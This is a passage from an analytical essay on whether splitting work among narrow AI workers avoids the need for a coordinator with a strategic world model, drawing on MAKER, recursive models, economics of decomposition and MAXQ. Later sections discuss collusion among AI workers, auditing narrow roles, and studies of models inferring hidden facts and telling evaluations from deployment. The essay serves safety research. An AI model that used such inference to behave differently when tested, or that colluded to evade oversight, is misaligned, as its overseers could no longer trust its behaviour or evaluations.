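This is because every sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer *k* ahead can be paired with one that has every vote reversed and ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original has *k* more correct votes than incorrect ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the reversed one. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it also gives the odds that the correct answer wins.

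A run is flawless only if all *s* steps are correct, which has probability

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

If 99% of votes are correct, the odds in favor of the right answer at each step are 99ᵏ to 1. For the 20-disk puzzle this gives:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Wrong moves expected in the whole run | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero |
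| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 0.011 | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four adds about one vote per step and nearly triples the chance of a perfect run. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, so the total number of votes grows roughly as *s* ln *s*.

This depends on keeping the pieces small. A worker that had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move would get all of them right about once in 23,000 attempts. MAKER would need a huge number of attempts before any correct answer got ahead in the vote.

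#### The run itself

The formula assumes that errors are independent. If the model makes the same mistake on a position every time, more votes will only confirm it. MAKER therefore discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, instead of repairing it. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that long responses came from workers that had become confused and were going in circles. About 10% of responses over 700 tokens were wrong, against about 1 in 1,000 of the shorter ones. Discarding the long responses hardly changed the overall error rate, because they were rare, but it reduced the number of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong.

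With a required lead of three votes, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The formula gives a 99.9% chance of an error-free run at an error rate of 1 in 1,000. One step still took 18 rounds of voting. In the failed attempts the paper shows for that step, the worker had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end.

#### What the workers didn't have to find out

Meyerson and colleagues put the solution strategy into every prompt: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A worker that follows these instructions never has to plan. They say they are testing models' ability to execute a plan, not to come up with one. They also take the definition of a step as given and call the automatic discovery of good decompositions an open question.

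The workers also knew the goal, since the prompt told them that the whole stack had to reach the third peg, but they had no memory of the run. MAKER is therefore very good evidence that a long job doesn't require a worker who follows it from beginning to end. It is much weaker evidence that a job can be done without a global plan, because every worker had the plan in a form it could apply.

An appendix reports a first attempt to have models do the splitting as well. Some workers propose ways to break a task into two simpler tasks and a rule for combining the results, and others vote on the proposals. Other workers solve the smallest pieces, and the system votes on these results too. It solved every multiplication problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is an advance on the Hanoi run, but schoolchildren learn how to split up a multiplication, and the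 method appears throughout a language model's training data.

Voting would also be less reliable for business decisions. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats MAKER as an example of the general principle that splitting a long task and cross-checking the parts can keep errors near zero. But its basic model does not cover debates between language models, whose messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. Votes on whether to enter the Japanese market would have the same problem. Twenty workers might give twenty different recommendations, and if most agreed, they might share a mistake.

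Meyerson and colleagues see a safety benefit in work this narrow. A worker with one small step has a limited view of the world and little influence over it, which makes the worker easier to audit. Running several workers independently on each step also makes it harder for them to collude. The benefit is real wherever such steps exist, but the paper's central question is whether there are important problems for which nobody can find them.

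### Models that call themselves

Several newer systems leave the splitting to the model. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built one for texts too long for a model to read. It stores the text in a programming environment, and the top-level model at first receives only a few facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model then writes code that looks at parts of the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a model on each piece. The code stores the results, and the top-level model receives a shortened printout before it decides what to do next.

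One of their tests has questions whose answers depend on nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own. It scored 43.9 with the programming environment but no calls to other models, 58.0 with one level of calls, and 76.0 with three levels. Much of the gain therefore came from the environment, but splitting the problem added a lot.

More levels did not always help. On a related test, the score of Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, fell from 48 to 26 with two levels of recursion instead of one. The model often made mistakes in its code, and the deeper calls repeated the problem. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which tried to reproduce the work with two other open models, reports that deeper recursion led them to overthink and make redundant calls.

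Zhang and colleagues also tried long reasoning problems made of parts that depend on each other. They ran GPT-5.2 alone, then as a recursive model, then as a recursive model with hints about how to split the problems. These are the percentages it solved:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive | Recursive, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
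| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did far worse when it had to find its own way to split the problem than when it didn't split the problem at all. It did best with hints. The large gains in logic and chess are harder to interpret, since some of them may come from being able to run code. But the mathematics results suggest that finding a good split was the hard part, and that the model could do the pieces well enough once it had one.

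Other researchers build the recursion into the way a model generates text. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model can pause its reasoning to write a question. A fresh copy answers it, and the original continues with only the answer added to its text. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares ways of training such models, in which the running copy reads only its own part of the problem. This is very close to the tree Ought imagined. A copy deep in the tree may have no information about the original question, but the copy at the root reads it and chooses the first split, so it needs at least a rough global plan.

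### Problems that resist splitting

Ngo's critique *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) uses its own writing as an example of a task that seems hard to split among AI services. To write it, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind nearly all the time. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a lot of background knowledge, and kept changing during the writing. Ngo couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay, or what the two would pass to each other.

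Like Shah, Ngo expects a system trained end to end, which learns its own internal divisions, to outperform one whose parts have jobs that people specified or could at least understand. Ngo thinks this probably counts against iterated amplification too, though less strongly, because the upper layers of a tree might split problems in ways no person could follow.

A current language model could easily read everything Ngo had read about Drexler and write the essay in one go. This handles the example by giving the whole job to one worker, which concedes the point about splitting. But conceding that does little to support the argument about power, because broad knowledge of a subject isn't a strategic model.

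John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes a broader objection based on how companies work. Wentworth accepts that some problems split very well, such as those solved by production lines and competitive markets. But a general method has to split every problem and subproblem it meets, and a single one that won't split can make the project fail. Wentworth thinks anyone who has worked at a technology company with more than a dozen people has seen how badly people split up intellectual work. For instance, a product designer who can also write code does much better than a designer and a programmer who have to explain things to each other.

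An engineer who joined the discussion gave an example from a team of ten that was designing a complicated device. The team members had to constantly explain things to each other until they all understood most of the project. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem was a different algorithm, and sometimes a chip problem went away when somebody realized that the team had slightly misunderstood the customer's requirements. A specialist who knew only the laser would have kept trying to improve the laser. The engineer expected the project to collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time.

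Wentworth also saw the relay experiment as confirmation. A participant had told Wentworth that progress rarely accumulated, and that eventually one player would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Shah had predicted much the same before anyone played, but drew the milder conclusion that ten minutes was too short for such hard puzzles. Shah would have been considerably more optimistic about thirty.

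### Would copies do better than colleagues?

Wei Dai questioned whether we can learn much about trees of copies from the record of human firms. Economists' theories of why firms are inefficient assume that a firm's members want different things. Without this assumption, Dai argued, most of the inefficiency disappears from the models, and it becomes puzzling that large hierarchical firms exist, since everyone could trade as independent contractors. The copies in an HCH tree would all want the same thing, so they might avoid most of the problems firms have.

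Wentworth replied that firms also have trouble with credit assignment, or working out how much each part contributed to a result. People distort the answer to make themselves look good, but it would be hard to find even if they didn't. Prices, for example, give people a reason to economize, but they also carry information about costs elsewhere in the system, which a group with a single shared goal would still need. Wentworth had worked at startups of about twenty people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

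Another commenter supported this with an example from a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another completely but spent hours each week negotiating over who could do what. Most of the negotiation stopped once they agreed that everyone could do as they liked and pay the house a set price for each unit of infection risk. Their honesty and shared aims had not been enough for them to know how much a walk with a friend was worth to the person who wanted to take it.

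Dai was not persuaded that this would hurt a tree of copies as much as it hurts a firm. People find it slow and expensive to learn the costs and benefits in someone else's part of the work, but HCH has, in theory, an unlimited supply of free labor. Dai also asked how Wentworth could tell from human firms which problems would remain once everyone's interests were the same. Even so, Dai was fairly skeptical of HCH overall, and Wentworth also worried that persuasive but wrong messages would spread up through the tree.

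Shah pointed out another advantage of using copies of one model. Developers can work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas a firm has to teach its procedures to each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that if the case for trees depends on this advantage, people should be testing such procedures.

MAKER fits both sides of this argument. Its workers are copies of one model, and they all follow a procedure that its designers wrote once. It also has no problem with credit assignment, because each move in the puzzle is either right or wrong whatever happens later. The bicycle-light company would have that problem. If it raised its prices, changed its battery and moved to a new distributor in the same quarter, and profit fell, somebody would have to find out which change was responsible. Copies of one model would have no reason to shift the blame, but a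 worker who saw only the battery couldn't identify the cause.

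## When a goal can be split: what passes between the parts

A worker who sees only the battery can still choose a good one if everything it needs to know about the rest of the company fits in a short message, such as a cost limit, a size and a delivery date. Based on experience of real firms, Wentworth doubted that a short message is usually enough. Economists, organization theorists and computer scientists have worked out more exactly when it is.

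### Strong links inside, weak links across

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described "nearly decomposable" systems, whose parts have strong internal interactions but interact only weakly with each other. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others, though in the long run they do affect it in an aggregate way.

Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building.

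The same idea has a mathematical form. Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference between them. In a table of these rates with the cubicles listed room by room, the large numbers all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room. Every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small limit ε.

Simon thought that boundaries between departments work like walls between rooms. The lighting company's designers talk to each other all day but to the people who handle Japanese regulations perhaps once a week, so they can work for a week from a summary of the rules. Simon admitted that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but thought that such systems are common in nature and society. He noted an exception in the economy, where household consumption is strongly linked to most industries. Money and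 engineers' time are similar exceptions in the lighting company, because every department wants some of both.

A problem that splits well is also far easier to solve. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Trying combinations blindly takes about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the average falls to about 500, because each dial becomes a separate task. A worker with one small piece of a problem needs a similar sign, within that piece, that it is right. The battery worker can test whether the battery lasts six months. A worker who sets prices has no sign as clear, because the effect of a price on five-year profit depends on what everybody else does.

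Weak links can also mislead, because their effects are not always small. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on Simon's work, points out that non-linear effects are a problem for near-decomposability. If a small change in one part can cause a large change in another, a summary that leaves out small changes may leave out the one that matters. For example, a certificate that arrives a week late matters little to the regulatory department, but the company may lose a year of sales if shops place their orders that week.

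### Two divisions and one price

Suppose the lighting company has 80 engineer-hours to share between two divisions. Division A makes rear lights and earns 12*a* − 0.1*a*² from *a* hours. Division B makes front lights and earns 8*b* − 0.05*b*² from *b* hours. Each extra hour in either division earns less than the one before. After *a* hours, another hour earns A about 12 − 0.2*a*, and after *b* hours, another earns B about 8 − 0.1*b*.

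The coordinator could ask for both formulas and work out the best split. It could also announce a price *p* for an engineer-hour, deduct it from each division's earnings, and ask how many hours each division wants. A division that wants to earn as much as it can will ask for hours until another one would bring in no more than it costs:

12 − 0.2*a* = *p*, so *a* = 60 − 5*p*

8 − 0.1*b* = *p*, so *b* = 80 − 10*p*

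The coordinator raises the price if the two requests add up to more than 80 hours and lowers it if they add up to less.

| Price per hour | A asks for | B asks for | Total | What the coordinator does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 110 | Raises the price |
| 5 | 35 | 30 | 65 | Lowers the price |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 80 | Stops |

At a price of 4, A earns 320 and B earns 240 before paying for their hours, a total of 560. No other split does better, because an extra hour is worth 4 in both divisions. Moving ten hours from A to B, for example, would reduce the total to 545.

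The coordinator needed only the total demand and the price. It didn't have to know what the engineers were designing or what either division earned. Division A didn't have to know that B existed, because the price reflected what an hour was worth elsewhere in the company.

Dantzig and Wolfe (1960), in *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs*, turned this kind of exchange into a general method. A linear program is a problem of maximizing a weighted sum, such as total profit, within limits that are also weighted sums, such as total hours. Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition works when some limits apply only within one part and others connect the parts. It runs in a loop:

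1. The coordinator sends prices for the shared resources to every part.
2. Each part works out its best plan at those prices and proposes it.
3. The coordinator finds the best mix of new and earlier proposals that fits the overall supply and demand.
4. That mix implies new prices, which the coordinator sends out.

The loop reaches the best plan in a finite number of rounds. Dantzig and Wolfe saw the loop as a reason to leave decisions to the managers of a firm's separate parts.

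Their coordinator announces prices and also chooses the mix. O'Neill, Sotkiewicz and colleagues explain in *Equilibrium Prices in Markets With Nonconvexities* (2001) why a price alone may not be enough even in a linear problem. If every hour brought A 4, A would do equally well at a price of 4 with no hours or all 80, so the coordinator would have to tell it how many to take. In the two-division example, a price alone determines the amounts only because the value of an extra hour keeps falling.

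Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) had already made a similar argument about whole economies. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle this week or which ship has room for more cargo. Nobody can collect all of it in one office and act on it in time, but prices let people use it where it is. When tin becomes scarce, most of its users need to know only that they should use less, not whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. In Hayek's account, nobody has to see the whole market, because what each person can see overlaps with what others see, and the effects of a shortage spread from one to the next.

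This is some of the best evidence for the reply from decomposition, because a market coordinates far more work than any company does, and nobody in it holds a global plan. But it doesn't show that the participants lack strategic models. Hayek's examples of people with valuable local knowledge include a trader who profits from differences between local prices, and such a trader may understand rivals very well. A market also has no goal of its own, while the lighting company's owners want a particular result.

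### A project that needs every engineer

Now suppose B replaces its old work with a single project, a light for the Japanese market. The project earns 700 if B gets all 80 hours and nothing if it gets fewer. Division A is unchanged. The best plan is to give B all the hours, since A can earn at most 360, which takes 60 hours.

No price leads to this plan. B will pay for 80 hours only if they cost no more than 700 in total, or 8.75 each. At that price A still wants 16.25 hours, so together they ask for 96.25, and at lower prices they ask for even more. At any price above 8.75, B drops out and A asks for fewer than 16.25 hours, so most of the engineers are idle. A coordinator that followed the old rule would keep raising and lowering the price around 8.75. If it settled on a price of 9, the company would earn about 158 instead of 700.

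Prices fail in this example because B's project can't be divided. Economists call a set of possible plans convex if any weighted average of two possible plans is also possible. Vietorisz explains in *Decentralization and Project Evaluation Under Economies of Scale and Indivisibilities* that the standard results about prices depend on this property. If B's project were divisible and earned 8.75 per hour, a price of 8.75 would work. A would take 16.25 hours, B would take 63.75, and the company would earn about 726. The mixing step in Dantzig and Wolfe's method also assumes that an average of two proposals makes sense, but doing half of the work on a Japanese light doesn't produce half of a light. Scarf (1981) says in *Production Sets with Indivisibilities* that without convexity, prices can neither support an efficient plan nor guide the search for one.

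The coordinator therefore has to compare whole plans. This is easy with two divisions, since 700 is more than 360. With 20 all-or-nothing projects, there are more than a million combinations, and the value of one project may depend on which others go ahead.

Vietorisz describes an example of this from the economist Hollis Chenery, in which a developing country could build a steel mill and an iron-ore mine. Each is profitable only if the other exists. Anyone who assesses either project alone will reject it, so the country gets neither. The lighting company would have the same problem with a light that charges only in a special dock. Vietorisz concludes that when such projects matter, the only reliable method is to analyze all the alternatives together. Vietorisz still thinks firms and governments need to decentralize, partly because people close to the work know the technical options and are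 the first to see when a plan needs changing.

The best plan may also change completely after a small change in circumstances. O'Neill and colleagues discuss a problem that Scarf devised, in which a planner must meet a fixed demand as cheaply as possible with two kinds of plant. A "smokestack" plant costs 53 to build, makes up to 16 units, and costs 3 per unit to run. A "high-tech" plant costs 30 to build, makes up to 7 units, and costs 2 per unit to run. These are the cheapest plans at four levels of demand:

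| Units needed | Smokestack plants | High-tech plants | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 3 | 2 | 388 |
| 62 | 3 | 2 | 391 |
| 63 | 0 | 9 | 396 |
| 64 | 4 | 0 | 404 |

The total cost rises fairly smoothly, but the plan changes abruptly. Going from 62 units to 63 removes every smokestack plant, and going from 63 to 64 removes every high-tech one. A plant manager who heard that the country needed one more unit could not tell from this whether the plant should exist.

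Electricity markets face this problem every day, because power plants have start-up costs and many can't run below a minimum output. *Does Financial Trading Smooth Non-Convex Markets?* (Stevens, Cramton and Toniotti, 2026) describes how PJM, the largest such market in the United States, deals with it. More than 1,400 plants take part, and their bids can include start-up costs and minimum running times. PJM finds the best plan across all the bids, then calculates prices. If a plant in the plan would lose money at those prices, PJM makes it a side payment.

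The lighting company could copy this. The coordinator would choose the Japanese project, charge 12 an hour, and pay B 260 for going ahead. At that price A wants no hours. B pays 960 for its engineers, receives 700 from the project and 260 from the coordinator, and breaks even. O'Neill and colleagues prove that payments of this kind can support the best plan in a broad class of problems with yes-or-no choices. However, the coordinator has to find the best plan before it can use their method to set payments that give the divisions a reason to accept it.

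Price signals work better when a company also has plenty of small, divisible work. In PJM's market, financial traders place bids that PJM can accept in any amount, many of them close to the market price. Stevens and colleagues argue that these bids smooth out the effects of the all-or-nothing ones. After PJM introduced a fee in 2020, trading fell sharply and side payments in the real-time market rose by 80%. Stevens and colleagues also cite an older theorem that the mismatch between supply and demand does not grow with the number of participants, so it matters less in a large market. A lighting company with hundreds of small jobs might therefore lose little by relying on prices, while one with two big projects could lose most of its profit.

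This may help with Wei Dai's puzzle about why large hierarchical firms exist if their members could trade as independent contractors. Scarf, in *Mathematical Programming and Economic Theory*, compares the internal organization of a large firm to an algorithm for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. As O'Neill and colleagues describe the comparison, the algorithm works through a tree of decisions, with branches like divisions and branching points like managers. Even people who all want the same thing would need someone to make such decisions, because no price would lead them to the best plan.

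PJM also shows that a coordinator may need little strategic awareness. Its market software compares plans for a grid that serves 67 million people, so it holds a very detailed global plan. But it doesn't need to represent what PJM could do with more authority or who might replace its managers. All-or-nothing projects require a coordinator to consider the whole project, but they don't by themselves require it to have a strategic model.

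### What happens after a subtask ends

The two divisions work at the same time, but many subtasks come one after another, and how one ends affects how well the next can go. The MAXQ method, from *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000), specifies exactly what someone has to know about the later subtasks. The paper applies it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. A programmer divides the task into subtasks, which may have subtasks of their own, and the system learns how to do each one.

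Suppose that the system is working on a task *i* in situation *s* and considers starting subtask *a*. The value of this choice is

*Q*(*i*, *s*, *a*) = *V*(*a*, *s*) + *C*(*i*, *s*, *a*).

The first term, *V*, is the reward the system can expect while it does the subtask. The second, *C*, is the completion term, the reward it can expect from then on until the larger task is finished. To calculate *C*, the system takes every situation *s*′ in which the subtask might end after *N* steps, and weights the value of continuing from there by its probability:

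*C*(*i*, *s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′, *N* | *s*, *a*) γᴺ *Q*(*i*, *s*′, π(*s*′)).

Here π(*s*′) is what the system would do next, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 there is no discount.

Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares that has to fetch a passenger from one of four places and take the passenger to another. Every action earns a reward of −1, and a successful delivery earns an additional 20. In one situation, the taxi is one move from the passenger, and the destination is seven moves from the passenger. Fetching the passenger takes one move and one pickup, for a total reward of −2. Delivering the passenger takes seven moves and one drop-off, for a total reward of 20 − 8 = 12. So for the choice to fetch the passenger, *V* is −2, *C* is 12, and the total value is 10.

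The part of the system that fetches the passenger doesn't need the passenger's destination. If the destination were two moves away instead of seven, the completion term would be 17, but the taxi would fetch the passenger the same way. The part that drives to a given place needs even less information, since it drives the same way with or without a passenger. Dietterich found that the system learns much faster when its subtasks can leave out irrelevant facts like these.

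#### Taking the wrong door

In the taxi example, a subtask can ignore what comes next because fetching the passenger always ends in the same situation. In Dietterich's second example, a maze, the first subtask can end in two different places. A robot starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one. Two doors connect the rooms, and every move carries a penalty of 1. The programmer divides the job into leaving the left room and then reaching the goal. The goal is two moves from the far side of the upper door and six from the far side of the lower one.

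The instruction to leave the room doesn't specify which door to use, so the robot learns to take the nearer one. Suppose it can get through the lower door in three moves or the upper door in five. It takes the lower door and reaches the goal in nine moves total, but the upper door would have gotten it there in seven. The robot left the room and then went from the door to the goal as quickly as possible, yet its whole route was two moves longer than necessary.

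Dietterich calls such a solution recursively optimal. Each subtask, judged on its own, is done as well as possible given how the system does the smaller subtasks inside it. A hierarchically optimal solution earns the most reward that the division into subtasks allows. Always leaving by the upper door is hierarchically optimal in this maze. In other problems, even the hierarchically optimal solution may be poor, because the programmer's division may rule out the best way to do the job.

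This can be fixed by telling the robot that ending at the upper door is worth −2 and ending at the lower door is worth −6. The subtask of leaving the room can then stay as narrow as before, since it requires only these two numbers, not a map of the right room. The numbers serve the same purpose as the price of an engineer-hour, which let one division see what its choice would cost the other.

One way to get the numbers from the other room is an earlier method Dietterich mentions, which starts with guesses, solves the whole problem, corrects the guesses and solves it again. It reaches a hierarchically optimal solution, but it isn't always faster than solving the problem without dividing it. In practice Dietterich leaves it to the programmer to say how good each ending is, and admits that mistakes are easy to make. For instance, if the programmer also allows the robot to move west and counts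 leaving the right room as a successful end to the second subtask, the robot may go back and forth between the rooms forever.

Dietterich nevertheless aims for recursive optimality because it lets the system learn each subtask without considering where it will be used. If a driving subtask depended on the passenger's final destination, the system would have to relearn it for every kind of trip.

#### Where the larger goal is kept

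A MAXQ system stores its information about the larger goal in the completion term. The subtask of fetching a passenger contains nothing about deliveries, but the taxi's top level has learned that a fetched passenger is worth 12 more in this situation. Splitting the job moves that information up a level, but the system still needs it.

The knowledge can be as simple as a number. The taxi system learned its 12 from many trips and can use it without representing why delivery is rewarded. A lighting company could learn some completion values the same way. After a few hundred battery orders, it might know that a delivery two weeks late costs about 3% of the profit on a light.

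The coordinator can't learn the value of entering Japan this way, because it will enter Japan only once. It has to predict what would follow, which requires a model of whatever the later profit depends on. Theorems on when a capable agent must contain a world model address a more general version of this step. For the lighting company, the model would have to include shops, distributors and the Japanese firms that already sell bicycle lights.

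### When local information is enough

Workers can do well on local information if four conditions hold:

1. The parts affect each other through a few quantities that a short message can report, such as total demand for engineers.
2. Small adjustments lead to the best plan, as they do when work is divisible and each extra hour earns less than the last.
3. Somebody knows the subtasks in advance and can say how good each possible ending is for the larger goal.
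4. The outside world responds to what one part does in the same way whatever the other parts are doing.

The Towers of Hanoi suited MAKER's narrow workers because MAKER's designers knew every step in advance and the disks don't react to the player. Raising a company's profit over five years is much harder to divide among such workers. Many of the decisions that affect profit most are about all-or-nothing projects, such as building a factory or entering a country, and the coordinator has to compare whole plans to choose between them.

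Open-ended goals also produce subtasks that nobody expected. Dietterich's method learns how to do subtasks but relies on a programmer to choose them, and in the taxi and maze examples the programmer could list them all. Suppose the lighting company learns halfway through its Japanese project that the main distributor accepts only lights with replaceable batteries. The battery worker's instructions cover cost, size and delivery date, so it will keep looking for a sealed battery until somebody sees that a finding from sales affects design. Whoever sees this needs to know how the subtasks fit together. Hayek thought economic problems arise only because circumstances change, and prices handle changes in scarcity well. But the worker could not learn from a higher price for sealed batteries that the product now needs a different kind.

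A global plan is enough for both of these difficulties, but not when outsiders such as rivals and regulators respond to the company as a whole. Simon's building avoids this problem because its outer walls are perfect insulators, and MAXQ avoids it by assuming that the chances of each result depend only on the current situation and the action taken. Suppose that each division plans a price cut in Japan that would earn 60 by itself. The leading Japanese firm will ignore one price cut, but it will see two as an attempt to take over the market and start a price war that costs the company 100. Both cuts together would then earn only 20, less than either would alone. Each division has good evidence for its own plan, since the rival has never responded to a single price cut.

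In this example, the divisions share no engineers, budget or suppliers. They affect each other only through the rival's judgment of what the company is trying to do. The coordinator could still manage this link with a price, by charging a division for price cuts that risk provoking the rival. To set the charge, it would need to estimate what the rival will notice, what it will think the company is planning, and how much damage it can do. The divisions' tasks could stay as narrow as before, but the coordinator would be using a strategic model of the company's position.

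## Whether a worker in a narrow role knows the larger purpose

Workers can keep their narrow tasks when the coordinator estimates how a rival will react to a price cut, but they may still know about rivals. A worker that ranks battery quotes could be a small program with a formula for price, size and delivery date, or a general language model with three sentences of instructions. The program contains little knowledge, whereas the model's role is narrow because the coordinator gives it a small task. Most workers in the AI teams of 2026 are general models with short instructions, so the argument from decomposition depends mainly on what the coordinator asks them to do.

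### Broad knowledge in a bounded task

*Reframing Superintelligence* describes how developers can restrict a component by limiting its knowledge or by training it for a single task. Drexler uses translation as an example of a task where limiting knowledge would do harm, because a system that translates any text has to know about human motives, cultural references, sports and technical subjects. Developers have strong reasons to add more of this knowledge, but the task stays bounded, and training for it gives the system no use for a strategy.

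Drexler expected developers to divide expertise among components in whatever way worked best, with a lot of overlap, rather than in a way that kept any component ignorant. A module that translates chemistry textbooks, for example, does better if it can draw on modules trained on mathematics.

Drexler concedes that it is an open question how many tasks resemble translation. Drexler's examples of tasks for which broad knowledge should be harmless in itself include driving cars and planning a city's transport. But the same understanding, Drexler says, could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations applied it to "unconstrained profit maximization", which is uncomfortably close to the lighting company example. The argument from translation covers the worker that compares quotes, but not whatever pursues the five-year goal.

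The worker comparing quotes is a general model trained for more than that task, however, so more depends on Drexler's other safeguard, withholding information. MAKER's single-move workers are an extreme case.

Carlsmith points out that this safeguard is limited because a sophisticated system that receives one kind of information might infer something strategically important from it, even if no human could have anticipated the inference. The battery worker might see that all the quotes are for a large order that meets Japanese standards, and conclude that the company is about to enter Japan. General training supplies the background knowledge for such inferences, so it is a poor way to keep a system ignorant of strategy.

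Drexler discusses a worst case in which nearly isolated systems infer a great deal about the world from very little, including the existence of other systems like themselves, and then collude. He responds that systems this capable would also infer that they work among different systems, including judges and competitors, and would see that collusion was risky. This may be a good argument against collusion, but it starts from the premise that a very capable worker might infer information withheld from it.

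Carlsmith considers specialization mostly as a way to make strategically aware planners less dangerous. A system skilled at one kind of science but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy seems about as useful for curing cancer as a system skilled at all of them, and much less of a threat. Carlsmith also imagines a system with broad abilities that plans strategically only on a narrow set of inputs. A designer who puts a general model in a worker's role hopes for roughly this.

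However, specialized systems that don't know the larger purpose may adapt badly when the job changes. If the Japanese distributor insists on replaceable batteries, the company can explain the change to a general worker in one sentence, but it might have to retrain a model trained only on sealed ones. For some jobs, such as designing a good railway system, there may be too little data to train a specialist in the first place. Carlsmith adds that narrow skills can also be dangerous, for instance if a system is very good at breaking into computers and copying itself.

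### What models infer from fragments

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer information that no single document contains. They trained GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and places with names like "City 50337". The hidden places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers from the hidden one, and they added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorized figures.

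They trained ten copies of the model on 25,225 examples each, then asked which city "City 50337" was, without showing any distances. The models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked to choose a typical food of the hidden place, with foods from neighboring countries as the wrong answers, they gave the correct food an average probability of 57%.

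In another task, the training examples contained only the results of coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin with a 70% chance of heads from one with an 80% chance with 90% confidence. The models were not very accurate in absolute terms, but the researchers could use the probabilities they gave to identify the coin each model had seen in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4.

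A lighting company could create the same conditions by accident if it trained its battery worker on five years of past orders. No single order shows that the company depends on one supplier, but the worker could infer this from the orders together.

Another result from the same study favors small contexts. When the researchers put up to 200 of the distance examples in the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities. A worker in a team also usually gets its fragments in the prompt. But the researchers did not let the model reason in writing before answering, which current models routinely do. In 2024, they thought models were unlikely to manage the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

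More recent work measures what a model can infer about its own situation from a single text, mostly by asking whether the text comes from a test or from real use. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school students on a range of such abilities. The median model scored below all three groups overall and beat them only at judging whether a text came from a model's training, evaluation or deployment.

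In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) studied this ability in more detail. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each one. One question was whether somebody would use the output or score it. They scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

The researchers then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real work. Guessing would give 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. They also often mistook real work for tests, answering "test" about half the time in a side experiment with real coding sessions. The models reacted partly to the writing style of the model that had produced the transcript, which explained 11% of the variation in scores.

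A model could also recognize a test from memory. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicting, partly because a model may have seen public benchmarks during training. It gives considerable weight to a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues in which models failed carefully designed tests of situational awareness.

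None of these experiments asked a worker to infer the project behind its subtask. A model that can tell real work from a test has some information about a request's purpose, but this is far short of recognizing that a lighting company wants to enter Japan, and even further from having a strategic model. On the five-level scale in *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), telling one context from another is the second level, while strategic reasoning about how a model's outputs will affect its own future existence, modification or deployment is the fourth.

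### Small models as workers

A company that doesn't want its workers to make such inferences could use workers that have less knowledge to draw on. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) recommends small models for most of the work in AI agents, though because they cost less. It counts a model as small if it runs well on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

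They argue that an agent's designers spend a lot of effort on prompts that confine a general model to a small part of its abilities, and that a small model trained for those prompts could do the same work and keep to the required format more reliably. They estimate that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimate that small models could take over 40–70% of the large-model calls in three open agent frameworks. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, repeats this second estimate.

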